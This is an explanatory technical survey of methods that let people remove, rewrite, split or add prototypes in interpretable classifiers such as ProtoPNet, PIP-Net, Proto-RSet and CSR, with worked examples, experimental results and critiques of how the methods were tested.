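The idea of correcting a model's reasons is older than its use with prototypes. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting (2019) proposed a loop called explanatory interactive learning. The program selects an unlabeled case and shows it to a person with an explanation. The person labels the case correctly and corrects the explanation, and the model learns from both.

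Correcting the explanation matters most when the model makes the right prediction for a bad reason. If it recognises a skin cancer by the ruler in the photograph, an expert can correct it by marking the ruler as irrelevant, but not by supplying the label "cancer", which it already predicts. The preprint of this work, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), describes a program called CAIPI that runs the loop with any classifier. CAIPI uses LIME, a method that estimates which parts of an input influenced a particular prediction, and converts corrections into extra training examples. A correction about a ruler could become several copies of the photograph in which the ruler has a different colour or is missing, all still labelled "cancer".

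*Trust in AI but not blindly*, a press account from analytica-world, describes such a correction. A neural network identified a plant disease very accurately from hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a photograph, but it focused on areas that plant experts considered irrelevant. After the correction, its detection rate fell slightly. This can happen even when the experts are right, because the irrelevant areas may also predict the disease in the test images, and the corrected model no longer uses them.

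Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022) point out in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* that correcting images one at a time takes a lot of work. An expert who outlines the bird in one photograph has to draw a new outline for the next. But rejecting a ruler prototype corrects how the model treats every photograph that contains a ruler.

### Setting a prototype's weight to zero

The most direct way to remove a prototype is to set its weight in the last layer to zero. In the invented two-class example, prototype A1 was a patch of ruler that supplied most of class A's score. The table shows what happens when an expert removes A1, and when the program then refits the remaining weights and raises A2's from 1 to 4.

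| Model | Weight of A1 | Weight of A2 | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.69 |
| A1 set to zero | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.27 |
| A1 set to zero, A2 refitted | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.55 |

Refitting restores the original diagnosis, but the diagnosis now depends entirely on A2. If A2's similarity score were 0.3 instead of 0.4, class A would have 1.2 points and its probability would drop to 0.45. In the original model, the same change would have left class A well ahead, at 0.67.

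In *But that's not why* (2022), Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues tested this kind of removal on a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species. They simulated the expert with a program that had the bird's outline in every photograph and rejected any prototype whose patch lay completely outside it. On average, the program rejected 206 prototypes, some of which had substantial weights. Removing them lowered accuracy from 77.8 to 77.0 per cent. Refitting the last layer raised it to 77.6 per cent, which is not significantly different from the original.

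The model probably still worked well because it lost only about one of its ten prototypes per species. The rule was also lenient, since a patch of twigs that included the tip of a tail counted as a bird. In one run of the original model, only 1,077 of the 2,000 prototypes overlapped the bird by at least 75 per cent.

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2024) showed in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* that people can correct PIP-Net by disabling prototypes by hand. They trained it to detect fractures in X-rays and to diagnose skin cancer, using only one label per image. PIP-Net forms its prototypes before it uses any labels, so a prototype can stand for anything that recurs in the images, whether or not it has medical meaning. According to Nauta and colleagues, this makes it easy to spot problems in the data, such as stray text in an X-ray or a wrong label.

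Refitting the last layer works only if the remaining prototypes are good enough to classify images without the removed one. Bontempelli and colleagues explain that they may not be when the confounder is strong. If the ruler alone almost always identifies the cancers in the training data, training does little to make A2 a good detector of anything. A2 ends up with a small weight and a vague match, and refitting can raise the weight but doesn't improve the match.

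The program could instead retrain the prototypes too, so that A2 can improve. But the ruler is still in the training images and predicts the label, so A2 may turn into a new ruler prototype. Bontempelli and colleagues expect this problem in iProto-TREX, a prototype classifier for text that lets users delete or swap prototypes but has no safeguard against relearning the ones they removed.

Refitting the last layer can still fail to remove a rejected prototype if the program only penalizes the prototype's weights. Donnelly and colleagues tested a version that set these weights to zero and then retrained the last layer with a penalty on them. Some of the weights grew back, and the total weight on supposedly removed prototypes increased as the team removed more of them. The program therefore has to hold the weights at zero while it adjusts the others. An expert can't tell from a confirmation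 message alone whether it does this.

### Retraining with a penalty on rejected patches

Bontempelli and colleagues designed ProtoPDebug to stop a retrained model from relearning a confounder. It shows the user each prototype with the training images that match it best, usually five, and highlights the matching area in each. If the user rejects an area, the program cuts it out, encodes it with the image network and stores the result in a list of forbidden patches. The user can forbid a patch for one class or for all of them, because snow, for example, may be a good reason to label a picture "winter" but a bad reason to label an animal "wolf". A second list holds patches that the user finds especially good.

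The program then retrains the network with ProtoPNet's usual objective and two additional terms. One of these, the forgetting loss, takes the highest similarity between any prototype of a class and any patch forbidden for that class, and averages these values over the classes. Suppose the ruler is forbidden for both classes in the invented case. If A1's squared distance from the ruler patch is 0.01 and every other prototype's is 1, the highest similarities are 4.62 for class A and 0.69 for class B, and the loss is 2.65. Moving A1 to a squared distance of 1 reduces the loss to 0.69. If A2 then moved close to the ruler, the loss would rise again. The forgetting loss has an advantage over deletion because it penalizes a match to the ruler by any prototype.

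The remembering loss trains the model to raise, for each class, the lowest similarity between any prototype and any approved patch. This keeps the model from losing good prototypes while it unlearns bad ones. When confounders are everywhere in the data, approved patches also give the model examples of the features it should use.

A controlled test of ProtoPDebug used photographs of five bird species. The training photographs of three species had coloured squares pasted into them, with a different colour for each species, and the test photographs had no squares. A plain ProtoPNet learned the squares and did far worse than one trained on clean photographs. With one marked example of each square, ProtoPDebug did as well as the clean model, although it occasionally learned to use water, which no one had marked as forbidden.

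The team compared ProtoPDebug with IAIA-BL, an earlier method that penalises prototypes for responding to pixels that an annotator marked as irrelevant. With three annotated images, IAIA-BL did no better than the plain ProtoPNet. With annotations for every training image, it still did worse than the clean model. However, both methods had the corrections from the start of training, so the test shows that ProtoPDebug can keep a known confounder out of a new model, which is easier than removing one from a finished model.

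A second experiment tested the full loop with natural backgrounds. The team chose five species for which ProtoPNet was especially prone to use the background, and recruited lay people online. In each round, ten new participants judged whether each highlighted patch showed part of the bird or only background. A patch counted as a confounder if 80 per cent of them said it was background. Participants took about six seconds per image and agreed 96 per cent of the time.

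At first the prototypes included branches and sky. After the first correction the model mostly avoided these but had started to use the sea for one species. After the second correction, participants accepted all the prototypes. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most members of a class and rarely assigns other items to it. The scores for two species rose by 0.26 each, and those for the other three rose by between 0.01 and 0.06.

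A measure of how much of the prototypes' response fell on the bird also rose, from 0.68 to 0.90. But some prototypes may have become near-copies of each other, which would explain why both prototypes had exactly the same value on this measure for four of the five species after the corrections, compared with two species before. The remembering loss could encourage such copies, because it is lowest when every prototype of a class resembles every approved patch.

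In the third experiment, a model had to use chest X-rays to tell patients with COVID-19 from people with no visible disease. Earlier research had found that classifiers trained on these images rely on differences in how hospitals took or annotated them. Four rounds of prototypes and corrections raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still poor for a diagnostic tool. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and justified this by the high agreement in the bird experiment. That justification is weak because judging whether a grey patch of lung is a valid sign of COVID-19 takes medical training, unlike telling a bird from the sky.

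Both bird experiments show that a retrained model can learn confounders that nobody has forbidden yet. Gerstenberger and colleagues counted these new confounders in the larger model, which covers 200 species. Besides setting weights to zero, they tried retraining with a penalty that, like the forgetting loss, pushes prototypes away from rejected patches. After the first round, between 38 and 77 prototypes lay completely outside the bird, and none of them showed the same patch as before. Removing them all took five rounds and about 350 simulated clicks.

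By then, 1,583 prototypes overlapped the bird by at least 75 per cent, but accuracy had fallen from 77.8 to 74.9 per cent. Setting the weights to zero and refitting had lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Gerstenberger and colleagues suggest that repeated retraining loses more information because it rules out larger parts of what the network can encode. Some of that information may have been about habitat, which helps to identify birds in the test photographs for the same reason as in training. Whether the lower accuracy is acceptable depends on whether the model will be used on birds in their usual surroundings.

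### Choosing among models that fit almost equally well

ProtoPDebug has to retrain the network after each round of feedback, and nobody knows beforehand how accurate the result will be. Proto-RSet, by Donnelly and colleagues, avoids this by computing a large family of models in advance. When a user rejects a prototype, the program switches to a model in that family that doesn't use it.

This is possible because many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given type whose training loss stays below a chosen limit. Training loss measures how badly a model fits the training data, and it is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the correct labels.

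Nobody can compute this set for a complete ProtoPNet, because the image network has too many parameters and the loss depends on them in complicated ways. Proto-RSet therefore starts from one trained ProtoPNet and keeps its prototypes and image network (the backbone) fixed. Only the weights in the last layer can vary, and each prototype can count only towards its own class. A model with 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes has 2,000 adjustable last-layer weights instead of 400,000.

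With everything else fixed, the loss forms a bowl over the possible weights, with a lowest point at w*. Near that point, a quadratic function approximates it:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

Here w is the list of weights, and H, called the Hessian, is a table that describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change, alone or in pairs. There is no term for the slope because the slope is zero at the bottom of the bowl. If θ is the highest loss allowed, a model belongs to the set when

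½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − loss(w*)

The weights that satisfy this condition fill an ellipsoid, which is an ellipse for two weights and a stretched ball for three. In most of their experiments, Donnelly and colleagues set θ 10 per cent above the lowest loss. Restricting each prototype to its own class also makes the calculation manageable by reducing H from 160 billion entries to 4 million for the model above.

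The invented case shows how removal works. Suppose that the weights of 2 for A1 and 1 for A2 give the lowest loss, 0.50, so that the limit is 0.55, and ignore class B's weights. Call the change in A1's weight a and the change in A2's weight b, and let the additional loss be

0.02a² + 0.015ab + 0.005b²

Removing A1 sets a to −2. If A2's weight stays at 1, the additional loss is 0.08, more than the 0.05 allowed. If A2's weight rises by 3, to 4, as in the refitted model above, the additional loss is 0.08 − 0.09 + 0.045, or 0.035, which is within the limit. On a graph with one axis for each weight, the acceptable models fill an ellipse, and all models without A1 lie on a straight line. The line lies inside the ellipse where A2's weight is between about 2.3 and 5.7, and Proto-RSet can choose any model on that stretch.

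With thousands of weights, the line becomes a hyperplane, its flat equivalent in many dimensions. If the hyperplane cuts through the ellipsoid, the cross-section is also an ellipsoid, so the program can remove further prototypes in the same way. If it misses the ellipsoid, every model in the set uses the prototype, and the program warns the user. In the invented case, a limit 5 per cent above the lowest loss would allow 0.025 of extra loss. The best model without A1 adds 0.035, so the program would not remove it.

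As in the invented case, removing a prototype can change the remaining weights considerably. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one least auklet prototype, the weight of another prototype of that species rose from 5.0 to 9.0. An expert who has approved the other prototypes should therefore check their new weights.

Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on images of birds, cars and dogs, using six backbones for each. Computing the set from a trained ProtoPNet took less than 20 minutes, and each removal took at most a few seconds. Accuracy on test images held steady as they removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes. According to the article's text, it also held steady with a simpler method that keeps the rejected weights at zero and refits all the others, so Proto-RSet's main advantages over that method are its speed and its warnings. Removing random prototypes is also an easy test,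 because models often rely heavily on the confounders worth removing.

### Lay users and planted squares

To test Proto-RSet with people, Donnelly and colleagues pasted coloured squares into the training photographs of 100 of 200 bird species, using a different colour for each species. They trained a ProtoPNet on these photographs and asked people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The 31 participants whose work the team accepted removed an average of 80.8 prototypes each (standard deviation 44.6). They took 33.6 minutes on average, including the time they spent looking at pictures.

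The researchers then gave each participant's list of removals to three other methods. The table shows the average computing time and the average change in accuracy on validation photographs, which had no squares. The numbers after ± are standard deviations.

| Method | Computing time in minutes | Change in accuracy in points |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
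| Weights set to zero | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Weights set to zero, last layer retrained | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

Proto-RSet took about a fiftieth of ProtoPDebug's computing time, and its effect on accuracy was much more predictable. ProtoPDebug's average result was better, but the standard deviation was 10.4 points, so one participant's edits could improve the model substantially while another's made it much worse. Retraining the last layer did about as well as Proto-RSet and took a few minutes longer. However, the version tested only penalises the weights of rejected prototypes, so the model may still have used some of them.

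Removing the squares with Proto-RSet did not make the model better at recognising birds without squares. Proto-RSet can only reweight existing prototypes, so if the squares made it unnecessary for the network to learn the shape of a species' beak, reweighting cannot add that feature. ProtoPDebug retrains the network and can find new features, which may be why it improved F1 so much in the experiment with natural backgrounds. An expert may therefore have to use ProtoPDebug on a badly confounded model, even though it is slower and less predictable.

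Donnelly and colleagues found that only 27 of the model's 1,509 prototypes were clearly confounded, so at least about two thirds of the prototypes the average participant removed were not in that group. Some of these extra prototypes may have responded partly to a square, but others were probably harmless. Because Proto-RSet kept accuracy nearly constant, participants had no sign that they were removing too many.

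The team excluded 20 of the 51 people who completed the task because they had found no more than two of the 27 prototypes or had removed more than two that came from photographs without a square. Only four people earned the bonus for finding and correcting all the errors within half an hour. Brightly coloured squares are about the easiest confounder to recognise, so experts looking for subtler ones would probably miss more.

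### When the program refuses a removal

Donnelly and colleagues also tried Proto-RSet on a model with 21 prototypes that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. They judged that ten of the prototypes either lay outside the lesion or duplicated another, and Proto-RSet removed nine of these. With the remaining 12, accuracy on test images rose from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent.

Proto-RSet reported that no model in the set could exclude the tenth prototype, which appeared to be a confounder. To check this warning, the researchers removed the prototype by hand and then repeated the other nine removals. Accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent. They conclude that Proto-RSet can identify changes that conflict strongly with the data and prevent an unexpected loss of performance.

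The experiment shows that the warning was right about accuracy, but not that the prototype was medically sound, because θ limits only the loss on the training data. Suppose nearly every training photograph of a cancer includes a ruler. A model without the ruler prototype would fit the training data much worse, so the program would block the removal because the confounder is strong. Accuracy would also fall on test photographs from the same clinics, since they would have the same rulers, and this would seem to confirm the warning.

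Donnelly and colleagues allowed for this problem in their experiment with coloured squares by raising the limit from 10 to 20 per cent above the lowest loss, because the squares, planted as confounders in the training photographs, made the training loss a less reliable guide. They could do this because they had planted the squares themselves. Someone with a real medical dataset doesn't know how far the confounders distort the loss, and a limit high enough to allow every removal would no longer protect accuracy.

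A warning also applies only to the model's current set of prototypes. The researchers later added 25 random patches from the training images of skin lesions as candidate prototypes. Nine of these were mainly background, so they removed them along with the original ten, including the one that the program had refused to remove. The resulting model had 27 prototypes and was as accurate as the original. The blocked prototype had seemed indispensable only because none of the other 20 original prototypes could replace it.

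An expert who receives a warning should therefore find out why the model depends on the prototype before agreeing to keep it. She may have misread the crop, which may show a valid sign of disease. The model may lack a good alternative, in which case new prototypes can help. If the data contain the confounder, she needs photographs from another source in which the ruler isn't correlated with the diagnosis. The skin-lesion experiment can't show how well clinicians make these distinctions, because no expert in skin disease removed the prototypes.

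Proto-RSet also cannot fully guarantee steady performance after an edit, because it uses a quadratic approximation of the loss that is most accurate near the minimum. When the weights change a lot, the true loss can differ from the approximation. The tests on birds, cars and dogs suggest that this matters little in practice, but the actual loss is easy to compute after an edit, and a careful developer would check it.

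### Confounders that remain

Proto-RSet guarantees that a rejected prototype has a weight of zero, but the confounder may still affect predictions if another prototype responds to it. In the invented case, suppose that half of A2's similarity score of 0.4 comes from the edge of the ruler. In the original model, the edge contributed only 0.2 points. After the expert removes A1, the obvious ruler prototype, and A2's weight rises to 4, the edge contributes 0.8 points. That is half of class A's new score, so the ruler still decides the diagnosis.

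Donnelly and colleagues looked for leftover squares in the bird model after one participant had removed prototypes. In Proto-RSet's model, 7 prototypes (0.5 per cent) still focused mainly on a square, compared with 21 (6.3 per cent) in ProtoPDebug's. These figures imply that Proto-RSet's model had about 1,400 prototypes in use and ProtoPDebug's only about 330, which partly explains why the percentages differ more than tenfold while the counts differ threefold.

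The comparison also favours Proto-RSet because the researchers picked the participant at random from only those who had found all 27 clearly confounded prototypes. Most participants had missed some, and Proto-RSet keeps any prototype that a person overlooks. Donnelly and colleagues note that Proto-RSet would have removed its seven leftover prototypes if the participant had marked them, whereas ProtoPDebug does not guarantee this. That is an advantage, provided that someone checks the model again after the first round.

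To remove a prototype, an expert also needs a display that highlights the right part of the picture. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* warns that imprecise highlighting like ProtoTree's can create "a false sense of bias". Imprecise highlighting may also have misled the simulated expert of Gerstenberger and colleagues, which located each prototype by enlarging the grid of similarities.

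No one can point to an invisible confounder, such as the JPEG compression that changed ProtoPNet's similarity scores. Bontempelli and colleagues warn that a malicious annotator could corrupt a model by rejecting good prototypes, and they recommend letting only trusted people use the editing tools.

To check that a removal worked, developers need to test whether the confounder still affects predictions, as well as inspect the list of prototypes. They can photograph the same lesion with and without a ruler, or erase the ruler from existing pictures, and compare the edited model's predictions. If the diagnosis changes, the model still relies on the ruler, even if no remaining prototype looks like one.

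## How can an expert change or add a prototype?

An expert should remove a prototype that matches a ruler, but many faulty prototypes contain something worth keeping. For example, a prototype may respond to both heads and wings, or show a poor example of a real sign of disease. A model may also have no prototype for a sign that matters. In these cases an expert has to tell the program what the prototype should be. The methods differ mainly in how she does this, which may be by writing a sentence, rejecting a picture, giving a rating, sorting patches or naming a medical finding.

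### Rewriting a prototype in words

Text is the easiest material to edit, because people can write a new prototype themselves. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, introduced ProSeNet, a prototype classifier for sequences such as sentences, vehicle fault logs and ECGs. It converts each sequence into one list of numbers and measures the distance d to each prototype's list. The similarity is exp(−d²), which is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 for sequences with nothing in common. The model then weights the similarities and adds them up, as ProtoPNet does.

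In one of their examples, the model classifies the restaurant review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" as negative. The prototype "good food but worst service" has a similarity of 0.69 and a weight of 2.1, so it contributes 1.45 points. "Service is really slow" has a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1, so it contributes 0.33.

Suppose an expert finds the first prototype too vague because "worst service" could refer to slow waiters or rude ones. The expert rewrites it as "good food but slow service", and the program runs the new sentence through the network to get its list of numbers. If the review's similarity to the new prototype is 0.85, the contribution rises from 1.45 to 1.79 at the old weight. Training then continues with the expert's prototype as a constraint so the rest of the model can adapt.

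The edit also affects reviews she didn't have in mind. A review that praises the food but complains about a rude waiter might have a similarity of 0.6 to the old prototype and only 0.2 to the new one. The prototype's contribution would drop from 1.26 to 0.42, and the model might classify the review as positive. Adding a separate prototype about rude waiters would avoid this.

Ming, Xu and colleagues tested edits with Mechanical Turk workers. According to *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024), participants read a text and chose the most similar prototype from a set that included the model's best match and several random ones. If enough participants chose a different prototype from the model's, the researchers updated the model by hand. They report that the edited model was easier to interpret and performed about as well as before.

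Anyone who can read restaurant reviews can judge whether two are alike, so a test that uses them reveals little about the mechanics and doctors who might edit prototypes of fault logs or ECGs. Edits to text prototypes also may not last, because a model such as iProto-TREX may relearn a prototype that a user has replaced.

### Rejecting a picture and letting training replace it

With the retraining method of Gerstenberger and colleagues, an expert only rejects a prototype, and training moves it somewhere else. She doesn't have to supply a replacement, such as a better picture of a bird's head, which she couldn't type in.

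The program stores the rejected prototype's list of numbers as an "antitype", a fixed point that repels prototypes. If d is the distance between a prototype and an antitype, the penalty is

penalty = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) / (−log ε)

With ε set to 0.0001, the penalty is 1 when the prototype lies exactly on the antitype, 0.5 at a squared distance of 0.01, and 0.08 at a squared distance of 1. A second penalty keeps prototypes within the range of values that real image patches can have, because a prototype could otherwise move away from the antitype into a region with no image patches. Projection then moves each prototype to the nearest real patch of its class.

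The model keeps all 2,000 prototypes, and the image network can stay unchanged. The simulation by Gerstenberger and colleagues used about 350 clicks, which would be much less work than the alternative they considered, outlining the bird in about 6,200 training photographs.

However, the expert cannot choose where the prototype goes next. It may settle on a useful wing marking, on another twig, or on a part of the bird that a different prototype already covers. To choose good replacements, a program needs some measure of what people consider good.

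### Rating prototypes from 1 to 5

Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, obtain this measure from ratings. Their method, R3, starts with a trained ProtoPNet. Raters see a bird photograph with a heat map of where a prototype matches it, and score it from 1 to 5 based on how much of the highlighted area lies on the bird. They can then add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the highlighted body part is.

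Six Mechanical Turk workers rated each of 700 combinations of prototype and photograph, and the team averaged their scores. It used 500 of these averages to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two heat maps people would rate higher. The team paired the rated heat maps and dropped pairs whose averages differed by less than half a point, which left about 49,000 comparisons for training.

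The reward model gives each heat map a reward between 0 and 1. For two heat maps with rewards r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Rewards of 0.7 and 0.4, for example, give a probability of 57 per cent. On comparisons from the 200 ratings the team had set aside, the reward model picked the higher-rated heat map 90 per cent of the time. It can therefore score every prototype on every photograph without more human ratings.

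The first step, reweighing, moves mediocre prototypes towards patches with high rewards. For each training photograph of the prototype's class, the program divides the reward by 100d² + 1, where d is the distance from the prototype to the best-matching patch. It tries to make the sum of these values as large as possible. Suppose a prototype lies halfway between a head patch with a reward of 0.8 and a branch patch with a reward of 0.2, at a squared distance of 0.01 from each. The sum is 0.4 + 0.1, or 0.5. Moving the prototype all the way to the head raises the sum to 0.84, while moving it all the way to the branch lowers the sum to 0.36.

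Reweighing can't fix a prototype that matches only background, because all the patches near it are also background and have low rewards. Reselection replaces these prototypes, and duplicates too. The program draws random patches from photographs of the same species until it finds one that has a high enough average reward and isn't used by another prototype. The team found that drawing at random gave more varied prototypes and took less time than searching for the highest reward.

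After these two steps, the rest of the network no longer fits its prototypes, and accuracy collapses. The last step therefore retrains the whole model with ProtoPNet's usual objective. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of the six versions the team tested, and averages over all six for the other measures. Activation precision measures how much of a prototype's strongest response falls on the bird.

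| Measure | Original | After reweighing and reselection | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, VGG-19 with ten prototypes per class | 77.6 | 50.4 | 79.6 |
| Accuracy, DenseNet-161 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 79.5 |
| Average reward | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Activation precision (%) | 73.2 | 86.1 | 86.8 |

Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.0 points in five of the six versions and fell by 0.3 points in the sixth, DenseNet-161. Some of the gains may come from the additional training, since the comparison is with ProtoPNet before the edits.

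The higher rewards are weak evidence that people would prefer the new prototypes, because the program chose them for their high scores on the same reward model that was then used to evaluate them. Activation precision is more independent, but it also depends on overlap with the bird, which the raters used as the basis for their scores. New human ratings would be a better test.

Each rating also covers only one photograph. Li, Netzorg and colleagues acknowledge that a prototype can therefore get high scores for matching the head in one picture and the wing in the next. They add that a reward model may penalise texture or contrast that confuses people but helps the classifier.

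### Sorting the patches of a mixed prototype

To repair a prototype that matches both heads and wings, a user has to see several of its patches together. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) introduces YoursProtoP, a method for PIP-Net that lets the user split such a prototype in two.

The user looks at the patches that match a prototype most strongly and decides whether they belong together. If they don't, she labels each patch as Concept A, Concept B or Something Else. The program then copies the filter that detects the prototype, along with its weights in the last layer. It trains the original filter on the Concept A patches and the copy on the Concept B patches.

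PIP-Net's weights for each patch add up to 1, so a larger weight for one of the two filters leaves less for the other. For example, if a head patch gave the old prototype a weight of 0.9, the original and the copy would each get about 0.47 after copying. The training penalty for a patch of concept A is the negative logarithm of the original filter's weight, so it would start at 0.75 and fall to 0.11 if that weight returned to 0.9. The program also picks patches that match other prototypes, to train both filters on what to ignore.

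Only the two filters change during this stage, but the other prototypes' shares of a patch can still change slightly because all the shares must add up to 1. Afterwards, the program resets the two filters' weights in the last layer and trains those weights briefly.

Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues recruited 54 people through the online platform Prolific, 18 each for photographs of birds, cars and pets. Each participant examined ten prototypes and, after the program made the splits, judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent than the old one. All figures except the times are percentages.

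| Measure | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged inconsistent | 91.7 | 86.1 | 70.6 |
| Splits judged an improvement | 88.3 | 84.2 | 80.4 |
| Agreement between users on labels | 89 | 87 | 50 |
| Average time (minutes:seconds) | 6:09 | 9:45 | 7:58 |

The first row doesn't show how common mixed prototypes are, because a program selected the ten prototypes whose patches fell into the most dissimilar groups. The second row is more encouraging, but participants were judging their own work and knew which prototypes were new. Raters who saw the old and new prototypes in random order, without knowing which were new, would give a more reliable answer.

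The team also measured purity, the share of a prototype's patches that show its most common body part. Splitting ten bird prototypes raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left accuracy at 84.3 per cent, though in this test the program, not an expert, sorted the patches. On artificial bird pictures, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, so an expert who splits many prototypes should check accuracy as she goes.

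### Correcting a medical finding in one case

Radiologists have names for what they see, such as "fluid in the lung" or "enlarged heart", and would rather correct these named findings than sort unnamed patches. In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025) built CSR, a classifier in which each prototype belongs to a named finding. It compares an X-ray with example patches for every finding and calculates the diagnosis from the similarity scores.

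A doctor who sees that the heart is normal can reject the finding "enlarged heart". The program then sets all similarity scores for that finding to zero and recalculates the diagnosis. She can also draw boxes around areas that the model should use or ignore. The program multiplies similarities by 1 in areas to use, 0 in areas to ignore, and 0.2 everywhere else. A similarity of 0.8 outside the boxes becomes 0.16, so a patch with a similarity of 0.5 in an area to use can become the best match.

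In an example from Huy, Tran and colleagues, CSR diagnoses fluid build-up in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) because it detects lung fluid and an enlarged heart. The doctor marks the supposed fluid as irrelevant, draws a box around an opaque area on the left of the image and rejects the enlarged heart. CSR then changes its diagnosis to tuberculosis.

In these corrections, the doctor corrects the evidence and the program recalculates the diagnosis using the same model. This differs from editing the model or overriding its answer, though she can still reject the new diagnosis.

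One medical student and one person without medical training tested the corrections on chest X-rays for tuberculosis. They made corrections only when the probabilities of the two most likely classes were less than 0.3 apart. Without corrections, the average F1 score was 0.944. The student raised it to 0.951 by rejecting findings, to 0.947 by drawing boxes and to 0.949 by doing both. The untrained participant, who could only draw boxes, reached 0.945. With only two participants, differences this small don't show which kind of correction works best.

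Huy, Tran and colleagues also asked a doctor to review the model's 1,400 prototypes before use, and 14 were permanently removed as a result. The F1 score dropped from 0.944 to 0.940, but the point of strongest response for tuberculosis lay inside the annotated lesion in 79.5 per cent of cases, up from 60.9 per cent. The team suspects that shortcuts accounted for some of the original model's slightly higher score.

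### Checking a correction before applying it

If CSR mistakes a scar for active tuberculosis, a doctor who draws a box around the scar can make the mistake worse, because the program then gives more weight to active tuberculosis. *GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) adds a check for such mismatches to CSR. The doctor draws a box and names the finding in it. The program then computes each finding's average similarity inside the box, and warns her if another finding's average exceeds that of the one she named by more than 0.05.

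The researchers tested the check without clinicians. They took correctly annotated boxes, gave some of them the wrong finding and counted the warnings. Suppressing some warnings when the prototypes for the named finding disagreed with one another could reduce false alarms, but the check then missed more errors. The table shows some of the settings they tried, with and without this filter.

| X-ray collection | Wrong labels caught (%) | Correct labels flagged (%) |
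|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, 3 findings | 85.1 | 16.4 |
| Tuberculosis, 3 findings | 44.5 | 3.4 |
| General chest X-rays, 14 findings | 92.1 | 73.1 |
| General chest X-rays, 14 findings | 17.9 | 4.6 |

Even with the first setting, most warnings would be false alarms if doctors rarely make mistakes. For example, if they mislabel 50 of 1,000 boxes, the check would flag about 43 of those but also about 156 of the 950 correct ones, so only about one warning in five would point to a real error.

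A more basic problem is that the check treats the model's interpretation of the box as the standard. Doctors correct a model when they think it has misread something, so the check will tend to warn them even when they are right. A warning can therefore only prompt the doctor to look again. The experiment counted warnings but didn't measure whether diagnoses improved after a correction. For this family of models, the only evidence on that comes from the two people who tested CSR.

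### Adding a finding that the model lacks

GRAPE is also meant to let a clinician add a finding by describing it in words. An existing model called BioViL-T turns the description into a list of numbers, which GRAPE converts into a "text anchor" that can be compared with image patches. Training pulls each known finding's prototypes towards its anchor. For a new finding, GRAPE creates 100 slightly different copies of the anchor to use as the first prototypes. GRAPE can then adjust these prototypes using a few labelled X-rays, without changing the rest of the model.

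Khanbayov and colleagues tested this by deleting a finding from a trained model and adding it back. With one labelled X-ray, the model's strongest response for active tuberculosis fell inside the annotated lesion in 6.8 per cent of cases, compared with 16.5 per cent for the fully trained model. A randomly chosen point would fall inside the lesion about 6.3 per cent of the time.

In that test the prototypes had started from random numbers, because the program ran without its text component. In a later comparison of both starting points, the text anchor did better for healed tuberculosis, but the random one mostly did better for active tuberculosis. So there is no good evidence yet that the written description helps.

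Adding a finding also changed how the model handled others. When the team re-added effusion (fluid around the lungs) to the model with 14 findings, the F1 score fell from 0.602 to 0.578 with one labelled image, 0.535 with five and 0.587 with twenty. For 19 to 46 per cent of the boxes drawn for other findings, a different finding now had the highest similarity. The new prototypes could outscore the old ones, even though the old ones hadn't moved. An expert who adds a prototype therefore needs to retest the whole model, even if the program changes nothing else.

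Tools that let clinicians make lasting changes like these are still at an early stage. In *Prototype-Based Learning for Healthcare*, Rana, Shaker and colleagues (2026) present a system that uses hospital check-ups to estimate disease risks. They report that they are still extending it to let medical staff correct its prototypes.

### What each method asks for and guarantees

The table compares the methods. "Antitypes" refers to the retraining method of Gerstenberger and colleagues.

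| Method | The user supplies | What the program retrains | Guarantee | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProSeNet | A new or better-matching sequence | The model, with the user's prototypes as constraints | None for other predictions | Mechanical Turk workers |
| Antitypes | A rejection | Prototypes and last layer | None about the replacement | A simulated user |
| R3 | Ratings from 1 to 5 | The whole network | None after retraining | Mechanical Turk workers gave ratings, and programs judged the results |
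| YoursProtoP | Patches sorted into two concepts | Two filters and their weights | Other filters stay the same | 54 lay users |
| CSR corrections | A rejected finding or a box | Nothing | A rejected finding counts for nothing in this case | One medical student and one untrained person |
| GRAPE additions | A description and a few labelled images | Only the new prototypes | Old prototypes don't move | Nobody, only automatic tests |

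None of the methods guarantees that predictions on other cases stay correct after a lasting change. Proto-RSet comes closest because it keeps the loss on the training data below a limit, but it can only reweight existing prototypes. Methods that create new prototypes lack this protection, so developers have to test the edited model on cases that were not used in training or in the expert's edits.

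### When experts disagree

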